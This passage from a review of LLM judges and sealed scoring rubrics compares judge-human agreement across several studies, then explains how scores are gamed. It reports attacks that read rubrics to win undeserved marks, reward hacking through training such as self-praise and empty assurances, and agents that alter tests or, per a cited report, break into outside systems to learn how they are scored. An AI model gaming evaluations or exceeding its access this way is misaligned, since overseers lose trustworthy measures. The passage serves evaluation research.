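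| Scorer | Agreement on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about a change caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 51 | 40 |
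| Boundary rule | 76.6% | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Answer key | 81.8% | 0 | 40 | 9 |

Moving from gpt-4.1-mini to gpt-4.1 made almost no difference. Sol was clearly better without the policy, but it cost about 3 cents per episode, compared with about a quarter of a cent for the smallest model. It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes, and it agreed with the humans much less than they agreed with each other.

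With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had found correct on all three questions. A shop that used this judge would catch nearly every bad refund but would have to reread most of the good ones. Adding the policy raised the share of episodes Sol failed from 64% to 96% among those with a wrong decision about a change, and from 20% to 73% among the fully correct ones. The gap between the two rates fell from 44 percentage points to about 23, so the policy made Sol stricter without making it better at telling good episodes from bad.

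Some of those 40 fails may be more defensible than they look. The annotators followed their own guideline in judging compliance by the final state, so a judge that reads the policy literally may fail an agent for skipping a required check even if the ruling turns out to be right. Im cites a separate study of the airline tasks, *Near-Miss* (2026), which found hidden policy violations in 8 to 17% of database changes even when the final state was correct. A scorer of decision quality would be right to fail such episodes. But these violations seem very unlikely to account for 40 out of 55, and Im does not sort the fails by cause.

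The boundary rule appears to beat every judge at no cost, partly because of how forbidden changes were defined. Im counted an episode as a forbidden change when the annotators rejected the decision and the agent had made a change that the task did not call for. The rule fails every episode with an uncalled-for change, so it had to catch all 11. It also used the answer key to determine whether each task called for a change, which the judges could not do. Im proposes that a live service could specify this in advance for each type of request. That would work for a request to read out an order's status, which should never change anything. It would not work for a refund claim, because whether the agent should pay is what the scorer has to determine.

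Even with that help, the rule caught only 24 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. In the shop example, the agent would be right to pay a refund but would send the customer ten times the price of the kettle.

### Compliance with the policy

No scorer agreed with the human labels on policy compliance more often than a rule that always answers "compliant", which agrees in 68.8% of episodes. The four main scorers agreed in 59.5 to 67.2% of episodes, and Sol with the policy agreed in 46.0%. The annotators agreed with each other in only 74.2%, so the best possible result was not much higher than the rule's.

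The test was also harder on the judges than necessary. Each judge gave one verdict per episode, and Im compared that verdict with the answers to all three questions. If an agent follows the policy but changes the wrong item in an order, a verdict of "fail" is right about the task but wrong about compliance. The annotators found 52 episodes wrong on the task and 37 in violation of the policy, so a judge that was perfect on the task would have disagreed with at least 15 of the compliance labels. The study therefore shows that an overall verdict is a poor measure of compliance, but not how well a judge would do if the evaluator asked it only about compliance, clause by clause, using rubrics like those in earlier sections.

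Other limits affect the whole study. The main judge and both agents were models from April 2025, all the judges came from OpenAI, and Im tried only one basic prompt. Im and a colleague also assigned the labels themselves, which is a reason for caution, but adjudication does not seem to explain the results. When Im kept only the labels on which both annotators had independently agreed, 10 forbidden changes remained, and the main judge still passed all of them.

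*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which Im cites, reports a result consistent with the main finding. In 9,876 episodes from the same benchmark, judges scored at most 0.65 at separating failed episodes from successful ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

Fixed rules also make mistakes, often in the opposite direction. According to Im, the closest earlier study is *AgentRewardBench* (2025), in which experts labelled 1,302 attempts by agents that use websites, recording whether each attempt succeeded, had side effects or repeated itself. The study compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rules, and the rules counted fewer successes than the experts did. Im's answer key also produced more false fails than false passes, so some of the disagreement between judge and key comes from errors in the key.

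### Closer agreement on narrower questions

Agreement can be much higher. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured which values an agent's behaviour expresses. Each of its 4,335 tasks puts two values in conflict without naming them. In the shop, such a task could involve an upset customer with an invalid claim, where paying her would show care and refusing her would show respect for authority.

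A model wrote a separate rubric for each task, with some items for each value. Psychologists proofread all 4,335 rubrics, repaired 327 and rewrote 46, and the rubrics then stayed fixed. Each item is one question about the agent's behaviour, with a weight from 1 to 5 and an anchor for each possible mark (0, 1 or 2). The score for a value is the weighted sum of its marks divided by the highest possible sum. The judge has to follow the anchors as written and rely more on tool results and changes to records than on the agent's stated reasoning. It also lists the steps in the record that support each mark.

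Psychologists then applied the same rubrics to 100 episodes without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model had acted. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.91. The psychologists and the judge also agreed in 92.0% of episodes on whether the agent had leaned towards one value, the other or neither. With 100 episodes, the plausible range for that agreement rate is about 86 to 96%.

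The main difference from Im's study is probably the questions. Im's judge had to work out what a long policy required, compare this with everything the agent did and give one verdict. Dong and colleagues' judge had to say whether the agent had done particular things, using a description of what each mark looks like. People also find specific questions easier. When psychologists rated the general quality of the tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, the average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.78, which implies about 0.54 for one psychologist's ratings by the Spearman–Brown formula. Most of the tasks were good, so there was little variation to measure, which lowers these figures. But when individual psychologists read model runs written to express one of two values, they named the right value 93.8% of the time.

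Each rubric also has to fit its task. Dong and colleagues checked whether the agent's actions in 1,200 episodes matched the checkpoints used to write each rubric. The checkpoints and the rubric scores indicated the same leaning in 90.6% of episodes. With checkpoints borrowed from another task about the same set of values, the figure fell to 42.1%, only slightly above the 39.5% they got by labelling a task's own checkpoints at random. This is a check of internal consistency, since the rubrics came from the same checkpoints, but it does suggest that an evaluator can't use one list of specific behaviours for every task. This is less of a problem for the shop, because all its refund claims fall under one short policy.

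A wide range of cases also raises the correlation, just as it raises agreement between reviewers. Suppose the judge and the reviewers each make errors with a variance of 1, and the true scores of the episodes have a variance of V. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

V / (V + 1)

The correlation is 0.91 when V is 10 and 0.5 when V is 1, although the scorers are equally careful in both cases. Dong and colleagues chose episodes from across the range of judge scores and built the tasks so that the two values would lead to visibly different behaviour. Two versions of the same refund agent would differ much less, so the correlation would be lower.

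A rank correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference in strictness between scorers, but that difference matters if the shop passes every episode above a fixed score. The psychologists weren't asked whether the agent had decided well, and two scorers can agree that an agent put care before authority but disagree about whether it should have paid.

### Scoring the reasoning behind forecasts

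Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared a judge with people on reasoning about the future, which is closer to the investment example. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, asks models for the probabilities of real events, such as a team winning a championship, along with a short rationale. An LLM judge scored the reasoning of five models from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- choice of sources
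- use of evidence
- how well the model combined the evidence
- whether the forecast followed from the reasoning
- recognition of uncertainty

Human raters scored 170 of the forecasts with the same rubric, without knowing which model had made them. On every criterion, the average difference between their scores and the judge's was less than half a point.

A small average difference is weak evidence that the judge agrees with people. If people give two forecasts a 2 and a 4, and the judge gives them a 4 and a 2, the average difference is zero even though the judge ranked them in the opposite order. Half a point is also larger than the gap between any two of the best four models, which averaged 3.88, 3.57, 3.48 and 3.41. The judge could have changed their order by scoring one of them slightly higher than people did.

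Forecasts are easier to check against outcomes than refunds are, because the outcomes eventually become known and luck evens out over many events. Yang and colleagues scored forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a model gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). GPT-5 forecast best of the five models and Llama 4 Scout worst, both on all 1,367 events and on a smaller set of 100. The judge also ranked them first and last for reasoning. It ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash second, which matches Gemini's forecasting rank on the smaller set, but Gemini came fourth on all the events. The judge's scores therefore identify the strongest and weakest forecasters but are little help in ranking the other three.

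### Medical advice in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested judges with broad criteria in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* and found much weaker agreement. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote 524 questions of the kind they might ask a doctor. Five language models and a local clinician wrote about 3,000 answers in English or Kinyarwanda. Six Rwandan general practitioners and five LLM judges then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. The judges got the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to favour longer answers.

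Williams and colleagues called a judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if they were at least 95% sure that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The table also gives the factor by which the odds of a higher score were multiplied for each standard deviation of extra answer length, so 1 means length had no effect.

| Scorer | Criteria with equivalent scores (of 11) | Overall tendency compared with the doctors | Effect of length |
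|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close, slightly harsher | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | 1.98 |
| Doctors | | | 1.20 |

Even Claude's results on its four criteria overstate how well it would replace a doctor in scoring a single answer. The test compares averages over many answers, so a judge that scores some answers too high and others too low can still pass if the errors cancel out. On the same answers, the judges agreed with one another much more than with the doctors. The weighted kappa averaged 0.53 between two judges, 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, and 0.32 between two doctors.

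The doctors' 0.32 also probably overstates how closely they agreed when scoring independently. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then discussed every criterion on which they differed by more than one point until the gap was one point or less. The researchers dropped the 18 cases in which the doctors could not settle their differences. They kept no record of how the scores changed, so nobody can calculate how well the doctors agreed before the discussions. If they agreed less well then, the judges were nearer to the human standard than the two figures suggest.

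All five judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the doctors marked some answers down. If a judge never takes off marks on a criterion, that criterion adds no information to the score. An evaluator can find such criteria quickly by counting how often the judge uses each mark.

Combining the judges helped only a little. The best weighted combination was equivalent to the doctors on five criteria, while a plain average of all five judges was equivalent on only one. Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit the same doctors' scores, so the weighted combination would probably do worse on new answers.

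The doctors were more likely than any of the LLM judges to give higher scores to answers from their own kind, which for them meant other clinicians. This preference may be partly justified, since a Rwandan clinician knows which drugs a village health post has. Williams and colleagues also note that, more generally, an LLM might disagree with doctors because it is closer to the right answer. The study had no standard independent of both, so it can't show which of them is wrong when they disagree.

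The argument for using LLM judges anyway is that they cost less. The doctors were paid $9.17 for each answer they scored, 75 times the cost of the most expensive judge, about 12 cents. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, an earlier paper on the same benchmark, estimates that checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the doctors' fee. At 12 cents an answer, the same checks would cost about $1.8 million.

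The savings depend on how well the judge works in the users' language. Four of the five judges gave scores further from the doctors' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda. MedGemma had the largest shift, while GPT-OSS's scores moved closer to the doctors'. Only 108 of the questions were in Kinyarwanda, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

### Why the results differ so much

Williams and colleagues contrast their result with HealthBench, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria they evaluated. GPT-4.1 is older than most of the judges in the Rwandan study, so a better model can't explain the difference. HealthBench's criteria are specific to each conversation, and the judge only has to decide whether a response meets them. A criterion might be that the response names the drug and the dose, whereas judges using the Rwandan rubric give a mark out of 5 for agreement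 with medical consensus. The two studies measured agreement differently, so the gap between 34 out of 34 and 4 out of 11 doesn't measure how much the rubric matters. But the direction of the gap is consistent with *Agent-ValueBench* and with RuVerBench, where the best judges came close to people when they checked one criterion at a time.

For the shop, this is a reason to ask "Did the agent read the delivery date before it ruled?" rather than "Did the agent follow the policy?" It also moves much of the human work from scoring episodes to writing criteria. If the criteria omit whether the shop has already refunded the order, the judge and the reviewers can agree on every item and still pass a duplicate refund.

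LLM judges vary in the direction of their errors as much as in the size. In Im's study, the small judges passed nearly everything, while a much stronger judge failed most of the good episodes once it had the policy. In the Rwanda study, GPT-5 was harsh and Gemini lenient with the same prompt and answers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that LLM judges are generally lenient, and has to compare a particular judge with human reviewers on some of the evaluator's own episodes to find out which way it errs.

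The table sets the four main comparisons side by side. A dash means that the study's main comparison gives no such figure.

| Study | What they scored | Scorers | Agreement between judge and humans | Agreement between humans | Direction of the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im | 120 customer-service episodes, on three yes-or-no questions | 2 annotators, 3 models as judges | 58 to 74% on task correctness, with full transcripts | 84% on the same question | False passes from the smaller models, false fails from Sol with the policy, balanced from Sol without it |
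| Dong and colleagues | 100 agent episodes, with a fixed rubric for each task | Psychologists, an LLM judge | Rank correlation of 0.91, same leaning in 92% | — (single psychologists named the intended value in 94% of model runs) | — |
| Yang and colleagues | Reasoning behind 170 forecasts, on five criteria | Human raters, an LLM judge | Average difference under 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5 | — | — |
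| Williams and colleagues | About 3,000 answers to medical questions, on 11 criteria | 6 doctors, 5 models as judges | Average weighted kappa of 0.22 | 0.32, after discussion | Harsh from GPT-5, lenient from Gemini, mixed from the others |

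## How scores are gamed, and what hiding the rubric prevents

None of those comparisons used agents that a developer had tuned to get high scores. A judge that agrees well with people when agents haven't been tuned this way may agree much less once developers use its scores to choose or train agents.

NIST, the American standards agency, explained in November 2025 what it counts as cheating in a test of an AI agent. Its definition doesn't depend on whether the agent broke a stated rule or should have known better. An unintended solution counts as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intent, because the score then no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to measure. An agent or its developer can get an undeserved score in this sense by three routes:

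| Route | What it takes | Does sealing the rubric block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rubric | The text, or access to the scoring program | Yes, while the seal holds |
| Learning from repeated scores | Many scored attempts | No, but limits on feedback slow it down |
| Exploiting a taste that judges share | A general idea of what judges reward | No |

### Attackers that have read the rubric

Two studies from 2026 gave a language model the rubric and had it write an answer that would score well without deserving to. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that press for a firm conclusion the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to say that they can't. An LLM wrote a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer to get the highest possible score, honestly or not, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it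 alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 also checked the attacking answer against a *certificate*, which lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The attack succeeded if the answer violated the certificate and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

One task requires an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents report no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. The attacking answer gave 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

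Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. The attack succeeded against 8% of the rubrics from Opus 5, the best of the eleven, and 26% of those from GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. On 45 tasks that Qin and colleagues chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it succeeded against 36% to 98% of the rubrics, depending on the model. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful handling of the evidence lowered the rates for the three models tested, but even the best model's rubrics still failed on 22% of the 45 tasks. Rubrics based on the certificates failed on none of them, though with only 45 attempts the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

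The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on which model checks the answers. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, it was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The good result for the certificate-based rubrics is more relevant to sealing than any of these percentages. An attacker gains little by reading a sound rubric, because the easiest way to score well is to do what it requires. Sealing is therefore most useful when the rubric has a fault the evaluator doesn't know about.

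*PReMISE*, a study from Amazon (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), tested whether answers could game general rubrics, which apply to many different prompts. For example, a judge whose rubric asks vaguely for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply may give high marks to a fluent one that invents a 60-day return window when the policy allows 30 days. In 46.4% of attacks, the answer got a high score and a separate model, which saw neither the score nor the attacker's strategy, confirmed that it violated the intent of the criterion. Roy and colleagues then rewrote the criteria to specify when they apply, what earns no marks and the maximum score for a flawed answer. This cut the rate to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519). The rubrics that produced the most agreement were not the hardest to game, so high agreement on ordinary answers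 doesn't show that a rubric will withstand an attack.

An agent with tools may also search for the scoring materials. NIST gives examples of models that altered tests or scoring code, and of others that searched the web for answers to benchmark questions. When the data company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had broken into an outside company's systems during an evaluation, apparently mainly to find out how they were being scored. Keeping the rubric out of an agent's files is not enough to stop agents like these.

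### Why training can raise the bias as well as the quality

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call gaming that arises this way *reward hacking*.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

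J = q + b + ε

Here q is the true quality of the answer, b is the judge's bias, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average b rises while the average q stays level or falls.

A simplified calculation shows how training can do this to a model that has never read the rubric. Suppose that 5% of the refund agent's replies say "I have carefully checked your order" when it has not, and that the judge gives these replies an unearned 0.10. Suppose also that skipping the check lowers their true quality by 0.04. The average advantage of a reply with this habit is

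d = (q₁ − q₀) + (b₁ − b₀) = −0.04 + 0.10 = 0.06

where 1 stands for replies with the habit and 0 for replies without it. The noise averages out, since it favours neither kind. If each training step multiplies the odds of the habit by eᵈ, then after t steps

odds(t) = odds(0) × e^(dt)

The habit spreads from 5% of replies to 50% in about 49 steps, and to 95% in about 98. By then, the average score has risen by 0.054 and the true quality has fallen by 0.036.

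Sealing the rubric doesn't change this calculation, because the training program requires only the scores. But a habit the agent never shows has odds of zero, which multiplication can't raise, so the agent must first show the habit by chance.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by planting biases in the scoring. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a judge that scored each answer by its rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for itself or a specific format. They tried each feature on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. They suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the model to find in time.

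The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin sooner if answers with the feature were about as likely to be good as answers without it. On the health tasks, blessing phrases were about equally common in good and bad answers, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers at first, and the model began exploiting it only at step 460. This fits the calculation above, where a smaller loss of quality increases d and makes the habit spread faster.

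Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But the planted bonus was large and simple, and the "clean" score also came from an LLM judge, so the experiment is better evidence of how reward hacking develops than of how common it is.

The study also tested ways to catch reward hacking from the training log. An LLM agent that compared early and late answers found all six cases. Its estimates of when they began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it dated one case 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. A line of self-praise looks harmless in a single answer, but is suspicious if such lines have become much more common since training began.

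### The training judge and stronger judges disagree

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found biases in its judges that no one had planted. The Scale AI study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The model received only the question during training, so the rubric was in effect sealed from it. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agrees more often with strong judges. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

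Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the training judge had newly begun to give the model credit. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
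|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% on both | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the judge, agreed with the panel on about four in five criteria. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong by the panel's standard. Training concentrates on a judge's mistakes, so an agreement rate measured beforehand can become outdated. On HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, the model trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

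The two training judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied what they had to state, or were merely on the right topic. A developer could therefore train an agent against an in-house judge and expect that some of what the agent learns will also earn undeserved credit from an evaluator's sealed judge.

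A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they scored lower for correctness, relevance and, above all, conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria about errors or things to avoid. Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing more negative criteria, like the shop's −5 for paying a claim that the policy doesn't allow, but it is hard to list every way an answer can go wrong.

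These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel consists of language models, which may share some of the training judges' faults.

### Learning a rubric without reading it

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how far the trained model came to act as if it had the rubric. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and collected its answers. Then they calculated how likely the same model was to write those answers from the question alone:

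gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

The gap is normally below zero and moves closer to zero as the model's behaviour without the rubric becomes more like its behaviour with it. In runs with the stronger training judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training. The model had apparently learned from the scores some of what it would have learned by reading the rubric. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, without needing a panel.

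*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another study involving Scale AI, came close to testing a sealed rubric. The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the current model on questions from a different benchmark, using that benchmark's rubrics, which the model had not trained on. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

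A fixed difference in strictness can't explain this, because it would move one curve up or down without making the two diverge. The model had apparently learned habits that earned high scores from the training judge regardless of the rubric. Late in training, its answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. An evaluator may therefore still get inflated scores with a new secret rubric if the developer has trained against the same judge.

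The study's proposed remedy, *rubric dropout*, varies which criteria count during training. At each step, the program drops a random share of the criteria, keeps at least three, and scores every answer to the same question on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever the program drops that criterion. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, an answer's lead over the average of its group has

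expected value = (1 − f) × (its lead on the full rubric)

variance = f(1 − f) × (sum of its squared leads on each criterion)

Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. When f is one half, both have an expected lead of 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and about 1.6 for the second. The training signal is therefore much less steady for a trick that raises the score on one criterion than for a broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved that it explains their results.

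The table gives their results for the largest model, averaged over steps 400 to 600. A criterion is over-credited if the training judge passes it and the stronger judge does not.

| Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's score, medical | Over-credited, medical | Stronger judge's score, science | Over-credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
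| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. On the medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

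Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same thing and the program drops each with probability one half, it drops all three only one time in eight. The rest of the time, the trick still raises the score. Dropping such criteria as a block improved the scores further. The same problem could arise when an evaluator scores each episode on a random part of a sealed rubric.

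### What each score gives away

A developer who can't train directly against the evaluator's judge can still submit successive versions of an agent and keep those that score well. How much the developer learns about a sealed rubric this way depends partly on how detailed the feedback is.

A pass or fail reveals at most one *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Im's main judge passed about 96% of episodes, so its verdicts carried about 0.24 bits on average. A report on ten yes-or-no criteria can reveal up to ten bits. Publishing only the total score instead of the mark on each criterion may not help much. The shop's four refund criteria have 16 possible combinations of marks, or up to four bits, and their weighted total can take ten values, or up to 3.3 bits.

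Suppose a developer knows that a sealed rubric has ten criteria from a list of 100 plausible ones. There are about 17 trillion possible choices, so identifying the right one takes about 44 bits of information. The developer would need at least 44 pass-or-fail results, or at least five reports that each give ten such results without naming the criteria. In practice it would take many more, because verdicts are noisy and partly reflect how good the agent is. If the reports name the criteria, a single report reveals the whole list. The developer may not need the whole list, since knowing which of two versions scored higher is enough to keep improving the score.

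Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked on the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where people submit entry after entry and see each one's score on a hidden test set. Under their rule, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the participant sees the old best score again. If k is the number of entries and n the number of test cases, the largest error in the published scores is at most in proportion to

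(log k / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of entries. Going from 100 to 10,000 entries could therefore multiply the error by 10, but it raises the Ladder's limit on error by only about 26%.

The rule works because it reveals little information. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.05, a participant can see at most about 20 improvements, however many entries they make. By Blum and Hardt's count, 1,000 entries would reveal no more than about 360 bits. Publishing all 1,000 scores, rounded to the same steps, could reveal about 4,400 bits.

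A participant with several accounts can get around part of this. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the organiser would need ten times as many cases for ten accounts.

If the shop used the Ladder, the developer would learn an agent's pass rate only when it clearly improved. This reduces the chance that a version wins by fitting quirks of a particular set of test cases, but it doesn't correct a biased judge. If empty assurances raise the judge's score on every refund, the improvement is large and repeatable, so the developer would still see it. The rule also makes honest repairs harder, because a developer who sees only an occasional pass rate can't tell which part of the agent to fix.

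### Hiding what will count

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who knows that the evaluator can't test everything. If the evaluator publishes the tasks, the developer does best by training only for them. The developer benefits from improving broadly when the evaluator picks tasks at random and in secret, provided the developer has a good idea of what users need and thinks the evaluator might test it.

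A score based on a few secret tasks is noisy, because its variance is roughly σ²/k, where k is the number of tasks and σ² is the variance of scores between tasks. Using more tasks makes the score steadier, but in this model the developer sees each task afterwards and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to pick. Suppose there are N possible tasks, the evaluator uses k of them in each round, and D is the largest difference there can be between two models on one task. After t rounds, the users' loss from the developer's narrow training is at most

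4D × kt / (kt + N)

With 400 tasks and five rounds, the limit on the loss is 0.05D if the evaluator uses one task per round and 0.44D if it uses ten. The loss can never exceed D, so the formula stops being informative once the limit passes D, which happens in the fourteenth round with ten tasks per round. The result is mainly useful for showing that repeated use makes a secret less effective, and does so sooner if each round reveals more.

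Truong and colleagues find that an evaluator can make up for this by changing the test over time, such as by adding tasks where users report failures. In their simulations, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the test, but rose and then fell with corrections. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the test slowly, which they say is close to what many benchmarks do by default.

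Their model hides the tasks but leaves the scoring method public, so it applies to sealed rubrics only by analogy. They mention a closer case from economics, in which Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied employers who hide how much each performance measure counts towards a reward. The shop could publish what it may check, such as the delivery date and the refund history, but keep the weights secret. The agent would then have reason to get everything on the list right.

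### How much the seal itself is worth

None of these studies scored the same agents both with the rubric shown and with it hidden, so none measured the direct effect of sealing it. In *ImpossibleRubrics* and *PReMISE*, the attacker always had the rubric. In the training study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model never had it and gamed the score anyway. Differences between these results can't be attributed to sealing, because the tasks, models and measures also differ.

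The shop could run the missing experiment itself. It would put the rubric in the agent's instructions for half of its test claims, leave it out for the other half, and score all the episodes with that rubric. Reviewers who have only the refund policy would score them as well. The second set of scores is necessary because a rubric can also help an agent honestly, for example by reminding it to check for an earlier refund. If S is the average rubric score and Q the average score from the reviewers, then

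inflation = (S_shown − S_hidden) − (Q_shown − Q_hidden)

Suppose that showing the rubric raises S from 0.60 to 0.80 and Q from 0.60 to 0.65. A quarter of the gain in S is real improvement, and the other 0.15 is inflation that sealing the rubric would have prevented. This comparison would underestimate the inflation because it leaves out anything a developer could do with the rubric over months of work.

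### Can agents game human reviewers too?

Human scores also consist of quality, bias and noise. Fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as LLM judges, as an earlier section explained, so an agent that learned to add them could raise both kinds of score. Qin and colleagues note that training on human preferences has led to higher scores for longer or more agreeable answers that are no better. Developers usually do this training with a *reward model*, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer, so some of the bias may come from the program rather than from people. Sealing the rubric would not help in either case, because the bias isn't written in the rubric.

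Human reviewers are harder to train against because they are slow and expensive. The medical training runs in Mahmoud and colleagues' study went through 12,519 questions five times. With just two answers to compare for each question, that would take about 125,000 scores. At the $9.17 per answer paid to the Rwandan doctors, the scores would cost more than $1.1 million. A developer can submit far fewer versions of an agent to human reviewers than to an LLM judge, and so has fewer chances to learn what the reviewers reward.

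Differences between reviewers also make scores harder to game. A trick that impresses one psychiatrist may not work on another with a different standard, and if the evaluator keeps changing who scores what, a developer can't tune an agent to any one person. A single LLM judge applies the same biases to every episode. Reviewers may also notice that the last twenty replies contained the same reassuring sentence, and tell the evaluator. An LLM judge that reads each episode in a separate call can't detect this repetition. None of these studies tested how often reviewers notice it, and a tired reviewer might miss it after two hundred refund cases.

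A sealed rubric can be easier to get from a pool of human reviewers than from an LLM judge, though, because every reviewer who uses it has read it and can repeat what it says.

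## How judge prompts and rubrics are kept sealed

Judges and reviewers have to read a rubric to score with it, so a sealed rubric always exists in readable form somewhere. Copies may be on the machine that runs the judge, in the files of the people who wrote the rubric and on the servers of the company that supplies the judge model. Reviewers also remember parts of it. Some sealing methods protect these copies, while others limit the damage from a leak or prove that nobody has changed the text.

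| Method | Whom others must trust | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
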